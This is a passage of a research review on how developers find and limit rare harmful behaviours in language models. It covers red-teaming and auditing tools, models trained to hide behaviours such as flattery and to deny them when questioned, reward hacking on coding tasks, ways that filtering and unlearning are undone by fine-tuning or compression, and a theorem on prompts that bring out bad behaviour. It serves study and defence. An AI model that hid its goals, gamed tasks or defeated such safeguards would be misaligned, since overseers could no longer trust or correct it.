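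Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often users will meet it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so the share of failures it finds can't be read as a probability. Their tool, RareTrap, searches for failures while keeping track of how rare they are.

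The method starts with random prompts from a fixed distribution. Suppose it tries 100 prompts, looking for answers that exceed a very high length limit, and keeps the ten with the longest answers. It makes small random changes to those ten, accepting only changes whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the ten, until it has 100 prompts again. It repeats the selection and changes once more, and in the third group 20 of the 100 answers exceed the limit. Only a tenth of the prompts passed each selection, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Trying the same number of random prompts would probably not have produced any answers over the limit.

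RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. Eshra and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It drew overlong answers from both and could make an estimate from as few as 200 answers. But its prompts are strings of tokens chosen using random numbers, and they may not resemble anything a person would type. The estimates also changed depending on which smaller model supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as forecasts of what users will see.

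A tool like Petri can give very different results depending on how researchers set it up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure three behaviours in models that write code, including reward hacking, in which the model uses an unintended trick to seem to complete an impossible task. Judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

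Earlier work had recommended giving the auditing model a real software project to draw on, to make tests more realistic. Doing so reduced the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 with one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 with another. Giving the auditor records of the tested model's past behaviour raised the score with all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the researchers supplied only the abstract of the paper describing the test that the records came from, although they had expected the records to help the auditor learn the model's weaknesses.

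The tested models were the same throughout, so these scores depend on how well the auditor understood what to look for as well as on how the tested model behaves. The other two behaviours showed no consistent effect. The three judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each average also comes from about 20 conversations, so a "rate" of reward hacking based on one such audit would mainly reflect the developer's choice of settings.

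Measuring how many behaviours a search misses requires models whose hidden behaviours are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training copies of Llama 3.3. Each copy was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country, and not to admit to it when asked. An investigator program running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

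The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, the tested model continued each one as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator received all the results. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped less, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

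The averages hide large differences between behaviors. The investigator found an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Access to Petri's transcripts raised the count for deference to 41 and lowered the count for concern for animals to 37.

How the researchers had planted the behaviour also mattered. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but it was hardly better than conversation alone when a model had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which turned up good evidence often didn't help, because the investigator used them too little or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

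These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one, runs a search that would find it 58% of the time, checks all ten guesses and finds none correct. That chance falls only to about 30%, or to 39% with the 35.5% search. A stronger investigator would do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. But researchers had deliberately trained in these behaviours and could reliably bring them out with suitable questions. A behaviour that appears once in a million conversations would be much harder to find.

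## Limiting harmful surprises

Developers cannot find every harmful behaviour before release, so they also try to make the remaining ones rarer or less damaging. They can leave material out of the training data, remove knowledge from the weights afterwards, limit answers to sources the user can open, train the model to decline when unsure, or check each answer before the user sees it. Each of these makes the model less useful in some way.

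### Leaving material out of the corpus

A model can't recall text it was never trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving text out of training limits a model's knowledge related to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

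A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Software then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. The stricter filter discarded all of the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main corpus. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those it rated harmless. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used in training.

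The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and ran a second version that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall, though the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

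Filtering matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train those further. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. But the computation for one such run costs only about $50, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They filtered virus data out of the training data for protein models and could restore the lost abilities for $80 or less. The text may be harder to get than the computation, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

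Filtering whole documents wastes harmless text and can miss short dangerous passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens from training, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model did no better than chance on questions from medical licensing exams, while its scores in biology and other subjects held up. It answered health questions that people commonly search for correctly only a tenth as often. The result shows how thoroughly a filter can remove a subject that people need.

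Filtering training data works less well for preventing tendencies such as rudeness than for keeping out specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on text without toxic language were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that a model can pick up such tendencies from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. A filter also catches only what it was designed to detect, so it would probably miss planted documents whose trigger phrase nobody has noticed.

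Commercial practice seems less ambitious than these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future versions.

### When the text is in the conversation

Filtering a model's training data limits what it can recall, but the model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal of knowledge from the weights can't control what a model does, because a user can put the knowledge back in the prompt.

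O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if its user could have run the same search. This is partly right, because a filtered model lacks the kind of link, such as the one between limes and blisters, that would let it work out what to search for. But it can still explain or combine documents that the user already has.

The researchers also tried a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes dangerous material. Models with this safeguard mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same fine-tuning. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied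 the text.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make an existing model forget them, which is called unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that lowered a model's score on dangerous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on general knowledge fell by less than one point. However, the method redirects the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

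Methods that do change the weights often hide knowledge without erasing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, then adjusted the first until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to the second's. Judged by its outputs, the first model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful from its earlier training.

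Removed knowledge can also return without anyone trying to restore it. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Doshi and Stickland showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on unrelated data brings it back. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to run large models on cheaper hardware. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stronger suppression alone doesn't mean better removal.

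Lee and colleagues found that it works better to train a new model with random weights to imitate the one that has unlearned. The new model learns the abilities that appear in the old model's outputs but not the hidden ones, and in some of their tests it relearned the forbidden subject almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Another version adds random noise to the old model's weights, then repairs the damage by the same kind of imitation. At its strongest setting, it took 60–80% as much computation as retraining on filtered data and required labels for only 0.01% of the data. Most of these experiments used very small models and simple subjects. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. A student with random weights is therefore probably safer than a damaged copy.

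### Limiting answers to named sources

A developer can also have a model search for documents, tell it to use only those, and make it cite one for each claim. The user can then open the pages the answer is based on, which isn't possible when the answer comes from the model's weights. This works only if the citations are accurate. *When fluency outpaces provenance* divides citation checking into whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose.

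The sources that AI answers cite now usually exist, but they often don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations by AI research agents working on unsolved biomedical questions, counting only those that led to a real paper. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the search results. The table also includes *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), which are described elsewhere.

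| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | About 30% unsupported |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 98,020 separate claims | About 11% insufficiently supported |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 15.9% cite the wrong paper, 46.7% support the claim only in part |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews | About 43% unsupported |

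The studies used different systems and different definitions of support, so the table can't show whether citations are improving. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues found theirs was too strict, and the 43% already includes a correction for this. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

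A possible reason is that writing a sentence and attaching a citation are partly separate processes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes how van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that uses retrieval and found that it can attach a citation to a statement that did not come from the cited passage. Ai2's research assistant, Asta, makes this easier to spot by labeling claims written without a supporting passage as "LLM memory" (*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, 2026).

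A supported statement can still be false, since the cited page may be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. Overviews were also least likely to cite sources for high-risk questions, citing none for 17.6% of them, compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions.

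Strict limits on sources also prevent some of the most useful surprises. If a search for "blisters on hands" returns only pages on eczema and burns, a model restricted to those pages can't suggest limes as the cause.

### Declining to answer

A model that says "I don't know" avoids making up an answer but may withhold a correct one. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about particular entities, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. When Llama did answer, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemma.

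Some newer models decline much more often, with GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to look. A low error rate doesn't by itself show that a model recognises what it doesn't know, because refusing half of all questions at random would also halve its errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare models at the same answer rate.

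Developers can adjust how often a model declines to answer by rewarding "I don't know" in training, just as tests can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for declining greatly reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since someone looking for ideas may want guesses that a pharmacist would not. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the instructions so that the model can adapt to it.

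Declining when unsure does nothing about confident mistakes, or about harmful answers that are true, such as a stranger's address.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Finally, developers can have software or another model inspect the finished answer and block or correct it. To find factual errors, the checker can split the answer into individual claims and compare each with a source, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes for medicine. To find harmful content, it can compare the answer with descriptions of what the developer forbids.

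*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined a check of this kind with an instruction to decline when evidence was missing. On 50 questions, three older OpenAI models gave unfounded answers 0–4% of the time, but two of them also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. For those two, the check added nothing because the instruction alone had removed the unfounded answers.

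False alarms are a bigger problem when harms are rare. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, a billion replies include 10,000 harmful ones. A checker that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless replies would let 100 harmful replies through and block about a million harmless ones. Only about 1% of the replies it blocks would be harmful. A stricter checker would catch some of the remaining 100 but would also block many more harmless replies.

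A checker may also lack the same information the user lacks. If an answer names an obscure drug interaction that appears in none of the checker's sources, the checker can't distinguish a valuable warning from an invented one. It also protects only people who use the developer's own service, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

### Whether any prompt can bring out any behaviour

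All these measures reduce the probability of harm, and a developer may want a guarantee that it is zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offered a proof that training and standing instructions can't give one. In its popular form, the argument says that some prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a probability above zero. The actual theorem needs more than that:

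1. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness.
2. The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. The weight α may be tiny but is above zero.
3. The bad component stays bad on average, with a score of at most γ (a number below zero), whatever the prompt.
4. Text from the bad component is distinctive. On average, each further sentence of it favours the bad component over the good one by more than β, measured as a natural logarithm.

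It follows that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and the prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The mechanism resembles the calculation about old bird names. A prompt full of bad sentences is evidence that a bad character is speaking, and the model continues in that voice.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggested values of up to 30 for log 1/α, which means the bad component's weight could be as low as about one in ten trillion, and between 5 and 20 for β. At β = 5, each bad sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 150, so seven sentences turn odds of one to ten trillion into about 150 to one in favour. At β = 20, two sentences are enough under the formula. The number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence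 and a half even at β = 5.

To test this, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. After about three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy. The result fits the theory, but the copy was only a substitute for the bad component, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model.

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt, which excludes many behaviours. A chatbot that insults one user in a million through an unlucky draw of tokens may have no hostile character for a prompt to strengthen, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes that α is above zero, and data filtering tries to make it zero. Filtering may nearly achieve this for knowledge, but a user can then supply the missing text, as Shumailov and colleagues argue. Their argument assumes only that the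 model can use what it reads, not that it is a mixture of characters.

The theorem covers a model on its own, with fixed weights. Wolf and colleagues extend it to a system that writes several answers and shows the best one, which requires only a slightly longer prompt. The proof doesn't cover a checker that can reject every answer. Such a checker can guarantee that users never see content it reliably recognises, though Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around current checkers.

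### Content and consequences

A developer can guarantee some things about the content of answers. For example, ordinary software can restrict a chatbot to displaying exact passages from an approved medical handbook, regardless of how the model behaves.

Harmless sentences can still have harmful consequences. A parent may read the correct adult dose and give it to a child. Someone with bad intentions may ask two harmless questions and combine the answers. A model may name the person behind a pseudonym using only true statements that the person published, and the harm comes from combining them. Wolf and colleagues' first premise is that each sentence has a fixed score, so even a model to which their theorem did not apply would be safe only to the extent that its sentences can be judged without knowing who reads them or what else those readers know.

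### What a filter removes along with the danger

The protein models show how blocking inferences that nobody has listed can also block useful ones. Maiwald and colleagues removed all virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. They then tested how well each model could rank mutations by their effect on a protein. This ability could help someone make a virus more dangerous or design a vaccine that will still work after the virus mutates.

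In the largest model, filtering lowered the average score on 31 virus tests by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, but hardly changed scores on 186 other tests. The loss was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. When the researchers tested how well the models predicted protein sequences, most of the loss fell on viruses that infect people but were not on their list of the most worrying pathogens. The filter therefore removed a good deal of ability that HIV researchers could use, but barely affected predictions about influenza, which was on the list.

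A narrower filter would keep more of the useful work, but someone would have to know beforehand which inferences are dangerous. To prevent a dangerous inference that nobody has foreseen, the developer can only remove the whole subject, along with any unforeseen useful ones. Unlearning has the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers misuse the term "machine unlearning", points out that a model that had truly forgotten some text would also lose every useful ability that depended on it.

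Developers can instead decide who gets the ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. An HIV researcher with access would get both the useful and the dangerous inferences, and the company would rely on its judgement of the researcher.
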